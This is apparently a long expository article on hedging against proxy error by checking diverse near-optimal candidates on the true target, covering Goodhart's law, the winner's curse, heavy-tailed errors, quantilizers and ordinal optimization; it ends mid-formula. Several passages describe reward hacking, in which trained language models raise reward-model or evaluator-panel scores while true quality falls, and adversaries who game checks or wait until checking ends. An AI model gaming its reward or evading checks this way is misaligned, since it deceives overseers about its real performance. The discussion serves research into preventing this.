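# Hedging against proxy error by checking several different near-optimal candidates on the true target

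## The problem and the procedure

A proxy is an easily computed score that people use in place of the quantity they care about, called the target. Engineers simulate a part before they build it, chemists compute how well a molecule should bind before they make it, and developers of language models train one model to predict how people would rate the answers of another. Measuring the target is slow or expensive. *Janus* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that testing one fast-charging scheme on a physical battery cell takes about four days, and that simulating one congestion-control design on a large computer network takes 11 to 27 hours. A search may have to compare thousands of candidates, which are complete solutions that can be scored with the proxy or measured on the target. Measuring them all on the target would take too long, so the search uses the proxy.

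The candidate with the highest proxy score may rank first because of an error in the proxy, and a wider search turns up more such errors. The resulting shortfall on the true target is called the winner's curse. One response is to take several candidates that score almost as well but differ from one another, measure them on the target, and use whichever does best.

### An invented example

Suppose a manufacturer wants the shelf bracket that carries the most weight. Building a bracket and loading it until it fails takes a day, so the designers first run a simulation. The simulation handles bending well but leaves out buckling, the sudden folding of a thin wall under compression. The table gives the simulation's scores for six candidates. The measured loads are what the designers would find if they built and tested all six, which they don't have time to do.

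| Bracket | Design | Screw holes | Proxy: simulated load (kg) | Target: measured load (kg) | Proxy error (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | thin-walled tube | 2 | 100 | 62 | +38 |
| A2 | thin-walled tube | 3 | 99 | 64 | +35 |
| A3 | thin-walled tube | 4 | 98 | 61 | +37 |
| B | triangular truss | 2 | 96 | 88 | +8 |
| C | folded plate | 2 | 95 | 93 | +2 |
| D | solid bar | 2 | 84 | 82 | +2 |

Proxy-only selection means using the candidate with the best proxy score without measuring anything. Here that candidate is A1, which fails at 62 kg; only A3 is weaker. But the simulation is fairly accurate for the other three designs, with errors of at most 8 kg.

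A candidate is near-optimal if its proxy score lies within a stated margin of the best score found. With a margin of 5 kg, five brackets qualify. D does not, although it would have beaten A1 by 20 kg on the target. Suppose the designers have three days and can do one check a day, where a check is a measurement of one candidate on the target. The number of candidates they can check is the checking budget, k, so here k = 3. If they check the three brackets with the highest scores, they break three thin-walled tubes and learn that the best of them holds 64 kg, 2 kg more than they would have got without checking.

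The missing buckling term causes a shared error. It inflates all three tubes' scores by roughly 37 kg, so when one tube fails early, they all do. The remaining scatter of a kilogram or two is independent error, which affects each candidate separately. Checking A1, B and C instead of the three tubes takes the same three days and yields a bracket that holds 93 kg.

A1, B and C are a diverse set because they differ by a stated distance measure, here the shape of the load-bearing part. If the designers had measured distance by the number of screw holes, A1, A2 and A3 would have counted as different, and B and C as copies of A1. A distance measure is useful here only if it tracks differences in proxy error. The designers have to guess which measure does this before they have tested any brackets to breaking point, and that guess is much of what makes the method difficult.

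### Four steps

Write P(x) for the proxy score of a candidate x, and T(x) for its value on the target.

1. Generate many candidates, scoring them on the proxy only.
2. Keep the near-optimal ones, that is, every x with P(x) ≥ P\* − m, where P\* is the best score found and m is the margin.
3. Thin these to k candidates that differ. A simple rule is to go down the list from the best score and keep a candidate only if it lies at least some minimum distance from everything already kept.
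4. Measure the k candidates on the target and use the one with the best result.

For the brackets, the rule in step 3 keeps A1, skips A2 and A3, and keeps B and C. The designers then choose the checked candidate with the highest T(x). If they checked the proxy's top scorer and the checks are exact, their choice scores at least as high on T as the one they would have made using the proxy alone, so they risk only the resources spent on the checks. They learn nothing about the unchecked candidates, one of which may be better still.

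*Robust Scheduling with GFlowNets* (Zhang, Rainone and colleagues, 2023) probably states the procedure most directly, applying it to schedules for running a program's operations on several devices. The paper describes the top-to-bottom rule but notes that nobody can rank all possible schedules. It therefore uses reward-proportional sampling, in which a trained model draws candidates with probability proportional to a function of their proxy score. Most of the diversity then comes from the sampler in step 1, and the k sampled schedules that go on to the target are chosen by proxy score alone.

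Step 4 relies on a rule that Ma and Zhao (2026) formalised in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*. A proxy may influence what the search tries next in any way, but only true measurements may decide which candidate wins. They proved that, under this rule, errors in the proxy can waste measurements but cannot make the certified conclusions less reliable. They also constructed a case with two candidates in which a search that counts its own predictions as measurements certifies the wrong one with probability one, without measuring anything.

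The procedure has no single founder and no agreed name. Operations researchers developed a version that generates alternative near-best solutions for decision-makers who have concerns the model leaves out. Energy planners compute systems that cost slightly more than the cheapest and differ in what gets built, and roboticists use simulation to find varied gaits for a robot to try. Drug researchers send a varied shortlist of computed hits to the laboratory, and Zhang and colleagues say they share the motivation for this practice. Machine learning researchers have trained samplers to produce such shortlists.

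### Goodhart's law

The general form of this problem is Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a pattern in past data tends to break down once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its popular form in 1997: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. (Here "target" means the number people pursue, which is called the proxy above.) Tests of AI models are a current example. According to *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), once developers train on data that includes a benchmark's items, or tune a model toward its raters' preferences, the score increasingly measures that effort and less the model's ability.

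Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms covered by Goodhart's law. Checking candidates on the true target helps with some of them more than others.

Regressional Goodhart is the mildest type. The proxy equals the target plus noise, so selecting for high scores also selects for lucky noise. To use the example in *Embedded Agency* (2019), a coach who drafts basketball players by height alone will get good players on average, but fewer stars than the coach would expect from their heights. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable with any inexact measure. Checking several candidates addresses it directly, because the coach can watch the ten tallest play and keep the best. The noise differs from player to player, so the ten don't need to be a varied group.

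In extremal Goodhart, the search leaves the region where the proxy and target were correlated. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with green fluorescent protein, for which measured brightness is available across many variants. They trained a proxy on sequences close to the natural one and used it to guide a search further out. As the selected sequences moved away from the training data, the proxy scores rose to about 5.6 while the measured fluorescence fell to about 2.9. The same thing happens with the thin-walled brackets, where a term that is negligible for thick walls dominates. Diversity helps here because candidates from different regions are unlikely to all lie where the proxy has broken down, and one sound candidate is enough, provided that the near-optimal set contains one. With a margin of 3 kg instead of 5, only the three tubes would have been near-optimal, and no way of choosing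 among them would have helped.

Causal Goodhart arises when the chooser's own action breaks the relationship between the proxy and the target. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a planner who uses a model of wind speeds to site windmills, and builds so many that they slow the wind. A single test windmill would perform as the model predicted. A check can therefore expose a causal failure only if it takes the same action at the same scale as the eventual use, which for windmills would mean building the whole farm once for each candidate.

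In the adversarial variant, someone else games the proxy to serve their own goals. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) takes an example from the historical literature. The authorities in French-colonial Hanoi paid a bounty for rat tails, so rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed. Counting live rats would have exposed this. But people who can game a proxy can often learn to game a check as well, or wait until the checking is over, and *Embedded Agency* lists such waiting among the reasons this variant is hard to observe early. Checking several different candidates offers little protection if the same adversary is behind all of them.

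In principle, checking several candidates addresses the regressional and extremal variants, but it addresses the causal variant only if the check reproduces the real intervention, and the adversarial variant only if the adversary cannot influence the check. The strength of the search in step 1 also matters. According to the rough ordering in *Embedded Agency*, regressional effects appear first as optimization grows stronger, followed by causal, extremal and then adversarial ones, so a procedure that worked after a modest search may be exposed to a different kind of error after a more powerful one.

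The categories are still used, for instance in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026), but *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be of much use and that the regressional effect does not seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection seems historically right, because nothing collapses when a coach drafts players by height, and Manheim and Garrabrant grant that their categories do not match the original discussion. The regressional case still matters for deciding when to check several candidates, because the loss is real.

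### Three other responses to a faulty proxy

If the designers knew that buckling was the problem, they could instead improve the proxy by adding a buckling term to their simulation. The tubes' scores would then fall to about their true values, and proxy-only selection would pick C. A general gain in accuracy may not be enough, though. Ma and Zhao proved that a proxy can explain nearly all the variation in the target and still give its top score to the worst candidate. A proxy's choices come within a given tolerance of the best on every possible list of candidates if and only if it never ranks two candidates in the wrong order when their target values differ by more than that tolerance.

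Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran a controlled test of repeated proxy improvement in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They trained language models to score well on a reward model, which is a learned predictor of human preference, and used a much larger reward model in place of human judges. In each of four rounds, they collected new preferences on the latest model's answers, retrained the proxy and optimized against it again. The proxies became more robust, especially when each round kept all the earlier data. For most methods, however, the gains shrank after the third round, and slight over-optimization remained after the fourth under every design they tried. Improving the proxy also combines well with checking. In the system of Liu and colleagues, a language model rewrites the proxies as real measurements come in, and a candidate enters the pool of accepted programs only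 after a real measurement. Over five design tasks, the system needed on average 59.1% fewer real evaluations to reach 99% of the improvement achieved by a matched search without evolving proxies.

Another response is to optimize the proxy less hard. Designers who picked at random among the five near-optimal brackets would get one that holds 73.6 kg on average, against 62 kg for A1, without checking any of them. Quantilizers, which draw at random from a top fraction of the options, are a formal version of this idea. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) supports it with a more general result. Under a stated condition, for any limit on how much information a proxy can carry about the true goal, some proxy within that limit improves on the present state of affairs, as long as the agent's capabilities are sufficiently constrained. How much restraint is wise depends on the errors.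 In the analysis in *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), optimizing harder keeps helping if extreme values are more common in the target than in the proxy's error. As extreme errors become more common, optimizing harder first stops helping and then does harm. Optimizing less hard requires no measurements, but the designers never find out that C holds 93 kg.

The remaining response is to combine several proxies, for example by averaging them. This helps with errors that the proxies don't share, but a second simulation that also left out buckling would repeat the first one's error about the tubes. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that groups of reward models did better than single ones, but some faults survived because every member made similar errors. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model trained against a panel of evaluators improved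 for a while, but then its true accuracy on school mathematics problems fell while the panel's score kept rising. The same late collapse had occurred with a single evaluator.

Agreement among the proxies gives no warning either. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) shows why. If an answer's true quality were lower by some amount and every judge's error were higher by the same amount, the scores and the disagreement between judges would stay the same, so the scores alone can't distinguish the two cases. Without further assumptions about the judges, distinguishing them requires a measurement from outside the panel, such as a check on the true target.

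## How choosing by the proxy alone loses true value

We can write a candidate's proxy score as U = V + X, where U is the proxy score (P(x) above), V is the true value (T(x)) and X is the error. The capital X is a different symbol from the small x that labels a candidate. The equation assumes nothing, because X is defined as the difference between U and V. Depending on how large the errors get and whether they are independent of V, a harder search may keep finding better candidates, end up with an ordinary one, or do damage.

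### Normal errors

Suppose the true value V and the error X are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, and the score is U = V + X. Let σᵥ, σₓ and σᵤ be the standard deviations of V, X and U. The variances of independent quantities add, so σᵤ² = σᵥ² + σₓ². The covariance of U and V is σᵥ², because X is independent of V, so their correlation is ρ = σᵥ² / (σᵥσᵤ) = σᵥ / σᵤ.

To find what a score implies about true value, split V into a multiple of the score and a remainder, V = bU + R. Setting b = σᵥ² / σᵤ² makes R uncorrelated with U. In this model uncorrelated quantities are also independent, so R averages zero whatever the score, and the expected true value of a candidate with score u is bu. Dividing by σᵥ gives

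E[V | U = u] / σᵥ = ρ × (u / σᵤ).

A candidate that stands z standard deviations above average on the proxy therefore stands, on average, ρz standard deviations above average on the target.

Suppose a search scores 1,000 candidates with a proxy whose correlation with the target is 0.5. The highest of 1,000 independent normal draws lies about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's expected true value is 0.5 × 3.24 = 1.62. The best candidate on the target lies at about 3.24, so choosing by the proxy alone yields half of the possible improvement.

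| Candidates searched | Highest proxy score | Its expected true value, ρ = 0.5 | Its expected true value, ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 1.38 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 2.26 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 2.92 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 2.43 | 4.38 |

(Scores are in standard deviations of the proxy, true values in standard deviations of the target.)

At ρ = 0.5, the errors have three times the variance of the true values, and on average three quarters of the winner's score is error. Roughly one winner in 30 is worse than an average candidate. On these assumptions, searching more candidates always raises the winner's expected true value, but going from 1,000 candidates to a million adds only 0.81.

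### The winner's curse

Besides missing the best candidate, choosing by the proxy alone can lead to the winner's curse, in which the chosen candidate's true value falls short of its score. This can happen even when the proxy is unbiased, so that each candidate's score equals its true value on average. The winner's score is at least as high as the score of the truly best candidate, which on average equals that candidate's true value. No candidate has a higher true value, so the winner's score exceeds its own true value on average, unless the errors never change which candidate comes top. This holds even if the errors are not normal or independent.

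In *The optimizer's curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) argued that decision analysts underrated this effect and that it may help explain why decision-makers distrust analysts' results. The alternative name "optimizer's curse" seems to come from their paper, according to a 2026 retrospective with the same title. Their simplest example has three options, all truly worth zero, and an unbiased estimate of each with a standard deviation of one. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the chosen option's true value falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average. With 30 such options, the average shortfall is about 2.

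Disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart, but slowly. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to “The Optimizer’s Curse”*, reran their simulation to fix an error. With true values one standard deviation apart, the chooser picks the best of the three options 73% of the time, and the average disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 reported in the original paper. With a gap of two standard deviations, the chooser picks the best option 92% of the time, and the average disappointment is 0.21.

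Smith and Winkler's remedy is to use Bayesian methods to shrink each estimate toward the value one would have expected before seeing it. In the normal model, this means multiplying the score by ρ². At ρ = 0.5, the best of 1,000 candidates scores 6.48 σᵥ, so its expected true value is a quarter of that, or 1.62 σᵥ.

Shrinking removes the disappointment, but it can change which candidate wins only if some scores are noisier than others. Suppose σᵥ = 1, candidate A scores 3 with an error variance of 3, and candidate B scores 2 with an error variance of 1/3. A's score shrinks to 0.75 and B's to 1.5, so B is the better choice. Shrinking could have led the bracket designers to a better choice only if someone had known beforehand that the simulation was unreliable for thin-walled tubes.

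The winner's curse also distorts estimates of how good the chosen candidate is. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2019) studies cases such as choosing the best policy in a randomized trial, where conventional estimates are biased and conventional confidence intervals unreliable. A check on the true target avoids this problem because its errors are independent of the proxy scores that picked the winner. But if the checks are noisy and the candidate with the best result is chosen, the bias returns on a smaller scale. When three equally good candidates are checked with an error of one standard deviation, the top result is on average 0.85 standard deviations too high. Measuring the final choice once more gives an unbiased estimate.

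### Heavy-tailed errors

Normal distributions have light tails, so very large values are extremely rare. Heavy-tailed distributions produce them much more often. Formally, a random variable X is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so that eᶜˣ P(X > x) grows without limit as x increases, for every c > 0.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) works out what happens when a search accepts only candidates that score above a threshold t, as t rises. The table gives the conditions for its two main results on this, with every limit taken as t goes to infinity.

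| | Heavy-tailed error | Light-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| Relation of V and X | independent | independent |
| Error X | P(X₁ + X₂ > t) / P(X > t) → 2, where X₁ and X₂ are independent draws of X | P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) → 0 |
| True value V | finite mean; tᵖ P(V > t) / P(X > t) → 0 for some p > 1 | finite mean; no upper bound |
| Average V among accepted candidates | → the average of V over all candidates | → infinity |

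The condition on X in the heavy-tailed column is slightly stronger than heavy-tailedness. It requires the sum of two draws to exceed a very high threshold about twice as often as a single draw does, because one huge draw nearly always accounts for the total. Power laws and the lognormal distribution satisfy it. The condition on V requires true value to have a much lighter tail than error. When both hold, a candidate with an extreme score is on average no better than one picked at random, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart.

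A candidate can pass a high proxy threshold because its true value is very high or because its error is very large. At a threshold of 10, a candidate with a true value of 2 needs an error above 8 to pass, while one with a true value of 0 needs an error above 10. If the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1, the better candidate is about 80 million times as likely to pass, and this ratio grows as the threshold rises. If the errors follow a power law with P(X > x) = x⁻³ for x above 1, the better candidate is only about twice as likely to pass. At a threshold of 100, it is only 6% more likely to pass, so passing is almost no evidence of true value.

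Some errors satisfy neither set of conditions. For an exponential error X, the ratio P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) is the same for every t ≥ 0. If P(X > x) = e⁻ˣ and the true value V is normal with a standard deviation of one, the average true value of the accepted candidates levels off at one standard deviation above the mean, so searching harder eventually gains practically nothing.

Kwa and colleagues were mainly concerned with language models. When developers train a model against a learned reward, they usually penalise it for moving away from the starting model. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy's error is heavy-tailed and true value is not, a model can get arbitrarily high proxy reward with an arbitrarily small penalty while its true value stays close to that of the starting model.

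To see whether real errors look like this, they examined the scores of two open reward models. They tested a small one on 30,000 strings of random tokens, and a medium-sized one on similar strings and on 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The distributions looked light-tailed, apart from one ambiguous result on random strings. They take light-tailed scores as a strong indication that the errors are light-tailed too, but they could search only a tiny part of the possible inputs.

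Choosing by the proxy can also lose true value when errors are light-tailed, if the errors depend on true value. Other researchers have measured true quality falling as reward-model scores rise, and Kwa and colleagues think such dependence is the likely explanation. In their counterexample, true value V is normal with variance 1. Candidates with V between −1 and 1 have normal errors with variance 4, and all the others have no error. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of V, but the highest scores go almost entirely to candidates with V between −1 and 1, because only they have errors. As the score threshold rises, the average true value of the accepted candidates levels off at 1 instead of growing without limit. The paper gives the limit as zero, but the distributions it states yield 1. Independence between error and true value is a strong assumption, and nobody can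 confirm it from proxy scores alone.

### How far down the ranking to check

The results in *Catastrophic Goodhart* suggest which candidates to check first, although the paper does not cover checking. If the errors are light-tailed and independent, expected true value falls steadily down the proxy ranking, so the checks should start at the top and work down. In the example with 1,000 candidates and ρ = 0.5, expected true value is 1.62 for the top candidate, 1.17 for the tenth and 0.64 for the hundredth.

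When proxy errors are heavy-tailed, the top-ranked candidates may be no better than average. Suppose a simulation crashes on five of 1,000 candidates, at random, and gives each of them an enormous score. For the other 995, its score correlates with true value at ρ = 0.9. The five crashed candidates take the top five places, but their expected true value is only average. The sixth has an expected true value 2.92 standard deviations above the mean. Checking the top three amounts to checking three random candidates, the best of which averages 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. Checking the first, second and tenth instead finds a candidate that averages at least 2.3.

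Designers rarely know in advance which situation they are in, but one wrong guess loses more than the other. With normal errors and ρ = 0.5, moving a check from the second candidate to the tenth lowers the checked candidate's expected value by only 0.3. In the crash example, keeping every check at the top loses nearly 1.5. This favours checking at least one candidate well below the top, and moving further down if the top scorers turn out to be ordinary. The margin m must be wide enough to allow this. In the crash example, a margin set relative to the highest score could exclude every sound candidate, so the designers would do better to define "near-optimal" by rank.

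### Features the proxy leaves out

If the proxy's error is independent of the true value, the worst expected result of a very hard search is a candidate of average true value. *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, a companion discussion of the tail results, explains this as a deliberate restriction, since earlier work had already formalised cases where pursuing one goal damages another. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) is one example of that work.

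In one model, a state of the world has L attributes that a person cares about, and the proxy covers only some of them. The true value is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute, and the proxy is continuous and strictly increasing in the attributes it covers. Each attribute has a minimum level. A shared constraint limits which states are feasible, and raising any attribute leaves less room to raise the others. An optimizer then makes the proxy as high as the constraint allows.

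If this process settles on some state, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. If one were above its floor, the optimizer could cut it slightly, use the freed allowance to increase an attribute in the proxy, and raise the score, so the process would not have settled.

The floor may be tolerable, but the paper's main theorem identifies when the result is a disaster. The theorem concerns the set of feasible states whose true value is at least some level u. Suppose this set is compact (closed and bounded) for every u, which roughly means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or bad. Then fully optimizing any incomplete proxy drives true value down to any chosen level or below it, provided that the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. If the set is not compact for some u, at least one incomplete proxy avoids this loss.

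Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a content recommender. Its designers care about the sum of four attributes (advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being), whose squares may add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality. Suppose for illustration that no attribute can go below zero, and that revenue and quality start at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a true value of 16. As the optimizer shifts resources toward revenue and quality, true value rises to 20, when all four attributes equal 5, and then falls. At the proxy's maximum, revenue and quality are 7.07 each, the other two are zero, and true value is 14.1. In terms of U = V + X, the proxy score U has risen by 12.1 from the start, the true value V has fallen by 1.9, and the error X has risen by 14.

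The loss here is modest because the floor is zero. Unlimited losses require a floor far below zero and a constraint under which further cuts to the omitted attributes keep freeing resources. The theorem assumes that all the attributes compete for the same limited resources, so it doesn't cover an omitted attribute that improves along with the proxy or takes no resources to maintain. The brackets fit the pattern because moving a fixed amount of metal outward into a wide, thin tube improves resistance to bending, which the simulation scores, but reduces resistance to buckling, which it omits.

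The same arithmetic shows why near-optimal candidates are worth having. Suppose the recommender's designers accept any state within 5% of the best proxy score. They can then cut revenue and quality from 7.07 to 6.72 each, which frees enough of the allowance to raise diversity and well-being from zero to 2.2 each. True value rises from 14.1 to 17.9, nearly two thirds of the way to the maximum of 20. With a margin of 10%, it can reach 18.9. Near the proxy's maximum, a small reduction in proxy score allows a large increase in whatever the proxy omits. However, a state with 6.72 each of revenue and quality and nothing else has the same proxy score as the state with a true value of 17.9, but a true value of only 13.4. The designers need a check that measures diversity and well-being to tell these two states apart.

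Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two other remedies. The first is for the optimizer to hold every omitted attribute constant, so that any gain on a suitably chosen proxy is a true gain, though they concede that this is hard when the omitted attributes are numerous and unknown. The second is for a person to inspect the state at regular intervals and replace the proxy each time with one that includes the attributes that matter most at the margin. If the optimizer wastes no resources and moves slowly compared with the inspections, true value rises in every interval until those attributes matter equally at the margin. Combining the two methods leads to the true optimum.

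A proxy can include every feature and still lead to very bad choices if it gets the value of one slightly wrong. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent that makes a long sequence of decisions. The true reward comes from reaching a final goal, but the proxy also gives a reward a twentieth as large for being at an intermediate step toward it. After reaching the final goal, the agent has to spend a very long time in a state with little reward before it can try again. Staying at the intermediate step earns the smaller reward in every period, so the policy with the highest average proxy reward keeps the agent there, and the agent never pursues the final goal.

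### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer is a way to limit the damage from proxy errors without knowing anything about them. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduces the proposal, which Taylor developed there for a 2016 workshop. A quantilizer needs a base distribution, a way of drawing candidates that people already trust to be reasonably safe, such as imitating what a person would do. It ranks the candidates by proxy score, keeps the top fraction q of the base distribution (the top tenth if q = 0.1), and draws one candidate at random from that part.

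Let b(x) be the probability of candidate x under the base distribution, Q(x) its probability under the quantilizer, and h(x) ≥ 0 any harm that the proxy misses. Keeping a fraction q of the base distribution means scaling up the probabilities that remain by 1/q, so no candidate's probability grows by more than that factor:

Q(x) ≤ b(x) / q for every x, and therefore

Σ Q(x) h(x) ≤ (1/q) Σ b(x) h(x).

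A quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times the expected harm of a base draw. If one base draw in 100,000 causes an accident, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes an accident in at most one draw in 1,000. An unrestricted maximizer has no such limit, because the highest-scoring candidate may be the one that causes the accident.

Quantilizing also achieves the highest expected score possible under this guarantee. A bound that covers every possible harm must cover harm caused by a single candidate x, so Q(x) ≤ b(x) / q. As *When to use quantilization* explains, the expected score under this cap is highest when the top-ranked candidates get as much probability as the cap allows.

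When the proxy's errors are normal, choosing at random among the top scorers loses a modest amount of true value. With ρ = 0.5, a random draw from the top 1% has an expected true value of 1.33, against 1.62 for the highest scorer of 1,000. In the crash example, where the highest scorer is an average candidate, a random draw from the top ten has an expected true value of about 1.3. The expected harm from selecting by proxy alone is also bounded when the search is a finite number of draws from the base distribution. A candidate can be chosen only if it is drawn, so the expected harm from choosing the highest scorer of n draws is at most n times that of a single draw.

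These guarantees depend on the quality of the base distribution. If ordinary actions often do great harm that an equally great benefit offsets, a quantilizer may keep the harm and lose the benefit. MIRI also notes that quantilizers behave poorly over repeated decisions. When harm comes only from a particular combination of two choices, quantilizing each choice separately at q = 1/8 can multiply the expected harm by 64, while quantilizing the pair together would limit the factor to 8. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions and gives an efficient algorithm, but only under the assumption that costs at different steps are independent.

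A quantilizer draws one candidate from the top fraction q and uses it without checking it. Someone could instead draw k candidates from that fraction, check them all and use the best. If checking means running the candidate, as when a robot tries out a gait, each trial carries its own risk, and the bound on total expected harm becomes k/q times the base harm. With q = 0.01 and five trials, one accident in 100,000 base draws becomes up to one in 200 batches. If the checks are harmless, only the candidate finally used can do damage. Its worst-case bound is still k/q times the base harm unless the check also measures that harm, because the choice may happen to favour a harmful candidate.

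## How many candidates to check, and why they should differ

Ordinal optimization is a method from operations research for choosing among designs that are slow to evaluate accurately. Ho, Sreenivas and Vakili introduced it in 1992 for systems such as factories and communication networks, where one reliable performance estimate may need a very long simulation. A short simulation may estimate every design's performance inaccurately and still rank many of the good ones near the top. The designer therefore takes k designs from the top of this rough ranking and evaluates only those accurately, where k is the checking budget.

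### Good-enough sets and alignment probability

Lau and Ho (1997), in *Universal Alignment Probabilities and Subset Selection for Ordinal Optimization*, worked out how many designs to check. They start with N designs drawn at random, usually 1,000. The good-enough set G contains the g designs that are truly best, and the selected set S contains the k designs picked for checking. The alignment probability is the probability that S contains at least j members of G. If S contains even one member of G, checking every design in S exactly and using the best one guarantees a design from the true top g.

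The alignment probability has a closed form if the designer picks S blindly, without any proxy:

P(|G ∩ S| ≥ j) = Σ C(g, i) × C(N − g, k − i) / C(N, k), summed from i = j up to the smaller of g and k.

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a things. For j = 1 the formula reduces to 1 − C(N − g, k) / C(N, k), which is one minus the probability that every pick misses.

Blind picking does better than most people would guess. If 67 of 1,000 designs are picked blindly, each pick has only about a 6.7% chance of being in the true top 67, but the probability that at least one of them is there is 0.99. With 48 picks and the true top 48, the probability is still 0.9. Lau and Ho compare this to the birthday paradox, in which 23 people are enough to make a shared birthday more likely than not.

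The guarantee concerns only rank. A design in the top 5% may be far worse than the best one if good designs are rare, and Lau and Ho note that a design in the top 1% of ten billion can still rank a hundred million places below the best. Their looser goal does, however, require a much smaller search.

Ranking designs by a proxy further reduces the number that need checking. Lau and Ho added random noise to the true values of 1,000 designs, took the k designs that then ranked highest, and repeated this 10,000 times for each of many cases. They fitted a formula to the values of k that reached an alignment probability of 0.95. The table shows the formula's results when true values are spread evenly. The correlation between proxy and target is about 0.45 when the noise is twice as wide as the range of true values, and about 0.71 when it is equally wide.

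| Goal (probability 0.95) | k, blind picking | k, correlation 0.45 | k, correlation 0.71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of the true top 20 | 138 | 65 | 47 |
| At least one of the true top 50 | 57 | 28 | 18 |

The blind figures come from the closed form. The other figures in the first row are Lau and Ho's own, and those in the second row come from their fitted formula. A poor proxy halves the number of checks, and a moderately good one cuts it by about two thirds. The fitted sizes are conservative because Lau and Ho used the most demanding case in each class of problem.

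In one test, Lau and Ho simulated 1,000 policies for a server that visits ten queues in turn. Each policy sets how many jobs the server may handle at each queue before moving on, and the aim is to keep waiting costs low. They ran the simulations until 16,753 jobs had arrived and treated the resulting ranking as the true one. After 161 arrivals, the 65 leading policies included six of the true top 20. After 330 arrivals, the 47 leading policies included twelve of them according to the printed lists, or ten according to the text. The true best policy ranked 59th after 161 arrivals and first after 330. Checking only the ten leaders after 161 arrivals would have missed it but found the second best.

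### The case against diversity

None of this requires the checked designs to differ from one another. Chin, Rowe and colleagues (2021) proved in *Ordinal Optimisation and the Offline Multiple Noisy Secretary Problem* that choosing the k highest scorers gives the best possible chance of including a candidate from the truly best 5%, or from whatever top fraction the designer considers acceptable. The proof assumes that the candidates are independent draws and that a higher proxy score never makes a high true value less likely. Under those assumptions, replacing a high scorer with a lower scorer of a different kind can't improve that chance.

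In the normal model of the previous section, with 1,000 candidates and a correlation of ρ = 0.5, the ten highest scorers include at least one of the truly best 5% of candidates about 99% of the time, compared with 40% for ten candidates picked at random. These probabilities depend only on ranks, so the proxy and target don't have to be normally distributed. *Ordinal Optimisation for the Gaussian Copula Model* (Chin, Rowe and colleagues, 2019) shows that the result holds whenever some rescaling of each would make the two jointly normal. The paper suggests job applications, robot controllers and candidate vaccines as uses.

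Scoring more candidates on the proxy doesn't always make up for checking too few on the true target. In the normal model, the chance of success with a fixed k approaches 1 as the search scores more candidates. The 2021 paper shows that for some other relationships between proxy and target, this chance levels off below 1, and only a larger k can raise that limit.

Anyone arguing for diversity must therefore show that one of the two conditions fails. The first fails when candidates share errors, and the second fails when extreme scores are mostly error, as with the crashed simulations described earlier.

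### Shared errors

Lau and Ho assume that the designs' errors are independent. They add that correlated errors can make it easier to identify good designs, citing a 1992 study by Deng, Ho and Hu that covered normally distributed noise. This is consistent with the bracket example, where a shared error ruined the top three candidates, because the two cases differ in how widely the candidates share the error.

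An error common to every candidate does not change the ranking. If a simulation overstates the strength of every bracket by 20 kg, the best bracket still comes first. Suppose that ρ = 0.5 and that nine tenths of the error variance is common to all 1,000 candidates. Only the remaining tenth can change the order, so the proxy ranks as well as one with a correlation of 0.88, and the top scorer's expected true value rises from 1.62 to 2.84 standard deviations. Lau and Ho's queue simulation applied each simulated event to all 1,000 policies at once, which tends to produce shared errors.

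When the proxy makes the same error on some candidates but not others, those candidates move up or down the ranking together. If they move up and fill the top places, checking several of them means checking the same mistake several times.

In another example, Lau and Ho took a function that rises overall but has 500 small waves, replaced it with a straight line, and used the line to look for low points among 1,000 random positions. Although the line left out every wave, sets of the recommended size reached their goal with a probability generally above 0.95. This worked because there were only about two sampled positions per wave, so neighbouring positions had almost unrelated errors. If the function had one broad wave instead, all the positions at the low end of the line could sit on the same hump, and the whole selected set would be poor.

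The cost of shared errors can be calculated in the normal model. With true values and scores in standard deviations, as before, a candidate with score z has true value V = ρz + R, where the residual R averages zero and has standard deviation √(1 − ρ²). For two candidates with equal scores, any difference in true value is a difference in proxy error. Now suppose that every pair of checked candidates has residuals with correlation r. We can write the residual of candidate i as

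Rᵢ = √(1 − ρ²) × (√r × C + √(1 − r) × Eᵢ),

where C and all the Eᵢ are independent normal variables with mean zero and variance one. C takes the same value for every candidate in the batch. It makes the whole batch better or worse than expected, but it can't make one member better than another, so choosing the best of the batch exploits only the Eᵢ. If all k candidates have the same score z, the expected true value of the best is

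ρz + mₖ × √(1 − ρ²) × √(1 − r),

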